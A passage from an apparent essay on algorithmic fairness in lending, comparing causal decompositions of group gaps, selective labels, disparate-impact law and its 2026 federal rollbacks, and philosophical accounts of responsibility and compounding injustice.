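where r1 and r0 are the two groups' rejection rates, and e1 and e0 are the amounts by which the predictor overestimates the share of good payers among the people rejected. Suppose 70% of z1 and 66% of z0 can repay, the lender rejects 20% of z1 and 60% of z0, and the predictor is 10 points too optimistic about both. The measured shares are 70 + 2 = 72% and 66 + 6 = 72%, so the true gap of 4 points disappears.

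*Selective Labels* follows Lear and Zhang, and Hu and Zhang, in calling the influence of present decisions on a gap direct and the influence of past decisions through the current state indirect. When outcomes are missing, the policy has a third influence, because the policy determines whose outcomes the predictor has to fill in. This third influence changes only the measured gap, so a lender that trains on that gap can appear to become fairer by changing whom it rejects, without improving the true gap.

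In a simulated lending test, four standard algorithms left average gaps in equality of opportunity between 0.30 and 0.41. Three of them were designed to be fair but had data only on the outcomes of approved applicants. An algorithm that fills in the missing outcomes and limits the predictor's error reduced the gap to 0.03. Starting with 1,000 units of money, it finished with 1,246, compared with about 1,625 for the others.

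Missing outcomes are a particular problem for benefit fairness, because a lender that has never approved low-scoring applicants from z0 cannot tell from its records how much a loan would benefit them.

### The methods compared

| Method | Cause | Outcome | What "direct" covers | Party each part points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Group membership | Discounted sum of rewards | The reward rule's use of group membership at a given state and decision | Direct: the environment. Indirect: the environment, the lender and the past, mixed together |
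| Lear and Zhang | The lender's policy, compared with never lending | Gap between groups in total qualification gain | What loans add to gains in the rounds when people receive them | Direct: the lender, though the environment sets the value of a loan. Indirect: earlier loans and the environment's response to them. Spurious: the environment and the starting gap |
| Ge and colleagues | One treatment policy instead of another | Average reward | Present or past treatment, by routes that bypass the mediators | All four parts: whoever chooses the treatment policy |
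| Hu and Zhang | Group membership | The decision in a late round | The lender's use of group membership in the current round | Short-term: the lender. Long-term: the starting gap, carried forward by the lender and the environment |
| Chen and colleagues | Group membership | Reward in each round | Routes that bypass the intermediate variables | Direct: the environment, or also the lender if its decision is not an intermediate variable. Indirect: whoever shapes the intermediate variables. Spurious: common causes |
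| Plečko | Group membership | Survival beyond each point in time | Routes that bypass the clinical variables recorded on admission | Direct: nobody in particular. Indirect: conditions before admission. Spurious: differences in age and social background |
| *Selective Labels* | The lender's policy | The measured gap in each round | The influence of present decisions | Direct and indirect: the lender, through present and past decisions. Error from missing outcomes: the lender's rejections and its predictor |

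## When does a causal contribution make someone responsible?

Knowing which paths carry a gap does not settle whether the people who control those paths are responsible for it. "Responsible" can mean that someone's rule produced the gap, that someone could close it, or that someone is at fault or owes a remedy. Deng and colleagues move from the first meaning to the last when they call the indirect part "indirect discrimination".

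### Three questions about one gap

In worlds A, B and C of the linear model, the gap is 5 in every round, of which 1 is direct and 4 is indirect. Whether someone is responsible for the indirect part depends on which of the three meanings of "responsible" is used.

| | What produces it | Who could end it | Who is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | An old lead of 2 points, to which the lender and the reward rule both respond | Anyone able to equalise the scores once, or the lender | Depends on how z1 got its lead |
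| World B | The lender, which gives z1 4 more at the same score | The lender | The lender, unless it has an excuse |
| World C | A transition rule that gives z1 2 new points every round, and the same responses as in World A | Whoever controls the transition rule, or the lender | Depends on who made the transition rule, and why |

Being able to close a gap is poor evidence of having caused it. The lender could end the indirect part of the gap in all three worlds, though in Worlds A and C it would have to lend 4 less to z1 than to z0 at the same score. A tax office that has nothing to do with lending could close the whole gap by paying z0 an extra 5 per round.

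Fault depends on facts that the model leaves out. The lead in World A could come from luck, from another bank's discrimination or from this lender's own discrimination a year earlier, and the model would give the same numbers in each case. Even in World B, the lender may have an excuse, such as a government order to favour z1.

### What the courts look for

In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (1996), the court asked how the employer would have treated the same employee with a different race. Pearl modelled his definition of the natural direct effect on this test. The outcome in the test is the employer's decision, so the direct arrow runs from group membership to that decision. Pearl notes that nobody in such a case is suing over the effect of sex on qualifications or of qualifications on hiring.

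For the lender, the corresponding quantity is h, its favouritism towards z1, which is positive only in World B. Deng and colleagues' direct effect is 1 in all three worlds, but it comes from the reward rule, so it is not evidence against the lender.

The indirect effect has a legal use too. Suppose a new law forbids employers to ask about gender, and they have no other way of finding out. Pearl points out that any remaining difference in hiring is then an indirect effect, which a legislator could estimate from data collected before the ban. (The estimate assumes that employers will judge everyone by the standards they used to apply to one of the groups.)

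US law also recognises claims of disparate impact, in which a neutral practice harms one group more than another without adequate justification. The landmark case is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), which Bohren and colleagues discuss in the 2023 version of their paper. The company required a high school diploma for transfers between jobs. Black employees were less likely to have one, partly because of discrimination in secondary education, and the diploma was unrelated to their ability to do the work. The Supreme Court ruled against the company. The requirement would have passed the *Carson* test, because Black and white employees with the same education had the same chance of a transfer.

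An employer can defend such a practice by showing that it is job-related and a business necessity. The claimant can still win by pointing to an alternative that would serve the employer equally well and do less harm. For the lender in Worlds A and C, the case would therefore depend on whether scores predict repayment and whether a less harmful predictor exists, neither of which an analyst can learn from the split.

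The next table divides the gap of 5 according to the lender's part in it.

| | Lender's use of group membership | Lender's response to scores | Not due to the lender's decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| World B | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| World C | 0 | 2 | 3 |

A *Carson*-style claim could cover the first column, and a disparate-impact claim could cover the second if the lender has no adequate defence. The last column contains the reward rule's bonus and whatever higher scores earn without a loan. The last two columns are easy to separate in a linear model but generally impossible to separate from data alone. Courts can avoid this problem because they compare decisions instead of rewards.

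### Disparate impact in late 2026

US federal agencies are abandoning disparate-impact claims. Several had used the standard to enforce Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. The Transportation Department announced in June 2026 that it was rescinding its version (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026). The Education Department followed in July, and will now treat a school policy that disproportionately harms one group as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional (Ma, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The old standard mattered most for school discipline, since Black students are more likely to be suspended or expelled. The Department of Health and Human Services has issued a similar final rule (KFF, *HHS’s Elimination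 of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026).

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, has sent a plan to withdraw its decades-old guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

These changes do not repeal any statute. Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, in 1991, so workers can still sue employers on that basis. Title VI gives people less protection because, since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), private individuals cannot sue to enforce its disparate-impact regulations. They depend on enforcement by the agencies that are now dropping those regulations.

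The Federal Trade Commission has also given up such cases, arguing that they exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The second argument is only partly right. Duke Power could have dropped its diploma requirement without considering anyone's race, and the lender in World A could equalise average loans by ignoring scores. The lender would need to use group membership only if it wanted equal average loans while still lending more to people with higher scores. If scores predict repayment, the business-necessity defence may allow the difference in average loans anyway.

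The European Union bans indirect discrimination through its equality directives, which member states must turn into national law, so an agency can't withdraw the ban. Under the race directive, a neutral rule is unlawful if it would put people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The legal scholar Howard concludes that a claimant does not need evidence that the group was actually disadvantaged. A claim could therefore succeed against a lender with too few customers in z0 for anyone to estimate an indirect effect.

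### Letting the institution choose the allowed paths

Defences such as business necessity in effect sort causal paths into allowed and forbidden ones. Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, propose that a lender publish its own classification before it uses a model, so that it cannot change the classification later. An auditor then calculates a harm rate, the share of applicants whose predicted decision would change if their gender were changed and this affected the decision only through the forbidden paths.

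They tested this on 10,000 synthetic loan applicants. In one version, women had credit scores about 50 points lower, and gender affected approval only through scores and debt, which the lender had declared allowed. The model approved 32.1% of men and 25.5% of women, but the harm rate was zero. When they added direct discrimination, the approval rates became 45.0% and 16.3%, and the harm rate rose to 0.43. But if the published graph left out the direct arrow from gender to approval, the measured harm rate fell to 0.012 and the audit missed the discrimination.

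A zero harm rate therefore means little if the lender chose the allowed paths to suit itself. The choice is also harder to agree on than the causal graph. Two experts working independently had an agreement score of 0.81 on which arrows exist and 0.74 on which ones to allow, where 1 is perfect agreement.

### Discrimination that arrives as a qualification

A difference in qualifications can result from someone else's discrimination. Bohren and colleagues define systemic discrimination as the part of a difference in treatment between equally qualified people that comes from direct discrimination in other decisions. The measure has two versions, depending on which group's decision rule the analyst applies to both groups, so it has the same baseline problem as the natural direct effect.

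It also depends on what "equally qualified" means. Bohren and colleagues imagine a nurse who records patients' histories and a physician who then decides whom to screen for cancer. Three economists study the physician:

- One gives the physician identical files for Black and white patients, and finds a slight preference for Black patients.
- Another gives patients identical histories to tell but lets the nurse write the files, and finds a slight preference for white patients.
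- A third compares patients who have the same actual cancer status, and finds a large preference for white patients.

All three are right. The nurse describes white patients' histories in more serious language, and the physician partly corrects for this. Black patients also know less about cancer in their families because their relatives saw doctors less often. By the *Carson* test, the physician discriminates against white patients, but Black patients with cancer are less likely to get screened.

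The experiment with recommendation letters measured these components separately. Its 296 hiring managers rated candidates for science and engineering jobs, and some applications paired a woman's name with a letter written for a man. The table uses the 2024 draft and shows the women's disadvantage as a percentage of a standard deviation. The effect of the name was calculated by subtraction.

| | Name and letter | Name only (not significant) | Letter only |
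|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of hiring | 28.6 | 2.0 | 26.6 |
| Wage | 31.4 | −11.3 | 42.7 |

Bohren and colleagues also tried to explain the gap by counting words about ability, leadership and independence in the letters, but controlling for these words barely reduced it. An analyst who recorded only those traits as intermediate variables would have called most of the gap direct and blamed the hiring managers.

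Knowing about earlier discrimination may not lead people to correct for it. In the 2023 version of their paper, Bohren and colleagues asked hiring managers to rate résumés for entry-level jobs. They varied work experience to match the rates at which white and Black applicants had progressed in an earlier study of hiring discrimination, and told the managers that this was the source of the differences. Résumés with Black names and less experience still scored about 20% of a standard deviation below those with white names and more experience. Nearly all of this gap came from the difference in experience rather than from the names.

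In another experiment from that version, participants earned money for accurately predicting workers' performance from a signal that they knew was biased against a randomly chosen group. Those who saw the signal corrected only part of the bias. A further set of participants, who saw only the first set's assessments, made no statistically significant correction. (The version published in 2025 concentrates on the callback and letter experiments.)

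It is hard to say what the hiring managers should have done. They hardly used race themselves, but their decisions passed on discrimination that they knew about. To correct for it, they would have had to rate the same résumé higher when it had a Black name, which is direct discrimination by the *Carson* test.

### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* gives numerical definitions that separate what someone caused from what they could have foreseen. An event's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that event. If a candidate wins a vote by 6 to 5, each supporter has a degree of 1, because any of them could have changed the result by switching their vote. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five others would have to switch before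 one supporter's vote mattered, so each has a degree of 1/6.

These degrees match ordinary judgments fairly well. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviews experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which the definition was better than two simpler models at predicting how people divide responsibility among team members.

For a long-run gap, the degrees depend on how the analyst words the outcome. Suppose the outcome in World B is that z1 gets more than z0. The lender's favouritism adds 4 to the gap and the reward rule's bonus adds 1. Removing either one alone still leaves a gap, so each has a degree of 1/2. If the outcome is instead that z1 gets at least 4 more, the favouritism has a degree of 1 and the bonus 0, because the gap is still 4 without the bonus. The definition counts how many changes are needed, not how large they are, so it cannot replace the split.

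An agent's degree of blame is their average degree of responsibility across the situations they thought possible. In a firing squad of ten, only one rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The person with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Suppose a lender's favouritism will create a lasting score gap only if loans affect later scores, and they do. The lender's degree of responsibility for the gap is 1. If the lender thought there was a 10% chance that loans affect later scores, its degree of blame is 0.1. But if checking its own records would have raised that estimate to 90%, a court might hold that it should have checked them and set its degree of blame at 0.9. Chockler and Halpern allow for either set of beliefs, and note that different legal theories have used each.

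They deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, so their definitions do not settle moral responsibility. Under these definitions, Truman was partly responsible and to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but judging whether dropping the bombs was wrong also requires asking what else he could have done. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) tries to address part of this omission by measuring how far an automated agent's behaviour was intentional. A split between paths does not measure intent, since a lender that chooses a neutral rule *because* it excludes z0 produces the same numbers as one that chooses the rule in good faith.

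### Answering for other people's injustice

On one view, decision-makers should be held responsible only for their own use of group membership. The lender in World B then owes z0 a remedy, while the lenders in Worlds A and C owe nothing because they treat people with the same score alike. This view fits the *Carson* test and the widespread belief that people should not have to remedy wrongs they did not commit.

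The view becomes implausible if it covers only a lender's *present* use of group membership. A lender could favour z1 for years, stop, and then deny responsibility for the resulting difference in scores. A US appeals court decided a similar case in *Local 189, United Papermakers v. United States* (1969). A paper company had once reserved its better jobs for white workers, and its seniority system still kept Black workers out of them. The court prohibited the system, except as far as safety and efficiency required it, because such a practice "carries forward the incidents of discrimination into the present". *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2017) revives this reasoning.

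A defender of the own-use view can accept this ruling, because the company was carrying forward its own discrimination. Hellman goes further and argues for a general duty not to compound injustice, whoever committed it. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2021), Hellman treats this duty as a reason against an action, but one that other reasons can outweigh. The 2020 draft of that article distinguishes it from the duties to compensate victims and to work towards more just institutions, which past injustice may also create.

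Hellman's duty gives the lender a reason not to lend by score if z1's lead in World A came from another bank's discrimination, but not if it came from luck. Discrimination can make a score inaccurate, in which case better data would make it fairer. But discrimination can also make people actually less able to repay, and then lending by even a perfectly accurate score passes the injustice on.

In *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, Lippert-Rasmussen finds several problems with this duty. Roughly, someone compounds an injustice when its results are part of their *reason* for disadvantaging the victims further. A lender compounds the injustice if it rejects a victim because of a low score that the injustice caused, but not if it rejects the same person by lottery, even though the loss is the same.

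In *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that some of the appeal of Hellman's duty comes from a separate duty of proportionality. Two cases show why it is hard to tell what our intuitions are responding to. Suppose two applicants have the same low score, one because of past discrimination and the other because of an illness. Anyone who thinks rejecting either is equally bad is probably responding to how badly off the applicants are, not to the injustice. Someone who thinks rejecting the first applicant is worse has an intuition that Hellman's duty explains.

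A more general objection is that a group difference need not be unjust at all. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, gives three arguments:

- A disadvantage in one area, such as loans, may be part of a distribution that is just overall.
- Justice concerns individuals, and group averages hide how benefits are spread within each group.
- If such differences were unjust in themselves, only strict equality would be just, and one could achieve that by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone.

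The last argument applies to the lender in the market-stall example, who could close the gap by rejecting everyone. The arguments show that the size of a well-being gap does not establish a wrong, but they are weaker against disparate-impact law, which allows a difference that the decision-maker can justify.

Someone may also owe a remedy without being at fault. Khaitan and Steel (2018), in *Wrongs, group disadvantage, and the legitimacy of indirect discrimination law*, place liability for indirect discrimination between negligence law, which corrects a wrong, and affirmative action, which redistributes. On this account, the lender in World A might have to change its rule even though it did nothing blameworthy, because changing the rule is a convenient way to stop the gap from growing or spreading.

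### Can anyone change race or sex alone?

Everything so far assumes that it makes sense to set Z to another value while leaving the other equations unchanged. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann challenged this in 2020, arguing that a cause has to be distinct from its effects, whereas many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what it means to be a man or a woman in a particular society. If women's concentration in certain subjects and jobs is part of what gender is, then it makes no sense to ask how a woman would fare as a man with everything else the same.

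Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart (2021) likewise argue that such counterfactuals need an explicit account of what a social category is. For the lender, "if this applicant had belonged to z1" could mean that the applicant had a different name on today's form or had lived a different life since birth. Changing only the name would leave the score the same, but a different life would probably change it.

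One reply is to change what people perceive rather than the person, as audit studies do when they change the name on a résumé. This preserves the effect of group membership on the lender's decision, and also its direct effect on the reward if that effect comes from other people's reactions, as when customers avoid stalls run by z0. But a name may also suggest social class, so even this experiment may change more than one perception.

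The effect through scores is harder to preserve because no single act of perception produces a score. Bohren and colleagues' method recovers only the part of this effect that comes from the earlier decisions they study.

Díaz's interventions offer another reply because they put random noise on an arrow in the causal diagram and leave a person's race or sex unchanged. In one example, gender affects wages partly through field of study. Noise on the arrow from gender to field of study describes a world in which people's preferences and opportunities for study do not depend on their gender. Díaz does not require that anyone be able to bring about such a world. The resulting measures describe which causal relations exist, so they can help explain what produces a gap, but they do not show which actions would change the outcome or who could close the gap.

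This reply answers the objection that nobody can *manipulate* race or sex. It does not fully answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, because drawing an arrow from gender to field of study still assumes that the two are distinct.

The next table shows what remains of the three-arrow split under each view.

| View of race or sex | Direct effect on the reward | Effect through the lender's use of group membership | Effect through scores |
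|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary cause | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Matters through perception | Remains where the reward depends on other people's reactions | Remains, and experiments can test it | Remains only for the earlier decisions studied |
| Information passed along arrows | Remains as a description | Remains as a description | Remains as a description |
| Not separable from its supposed effects | Only a difference in rewards between people with the same scores and loans | Only a difference in loans between people with the same scores | Only a difference in scores between the groups |

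The formulas give the same numbers in every row. Under the last view, a direct effect of 0.7 means only that members of z1 received 0.7 more on average than members of z0 with the same scores and loans. A claimant could still use that figure to show unequal treatment. But to call the treatment discriminatory, the claimant would have to argue that people with the same scores and loans are entitled to the same reward, which is a moral argument about the groups' situations, not a prediction about what would happen if someone's group changed.
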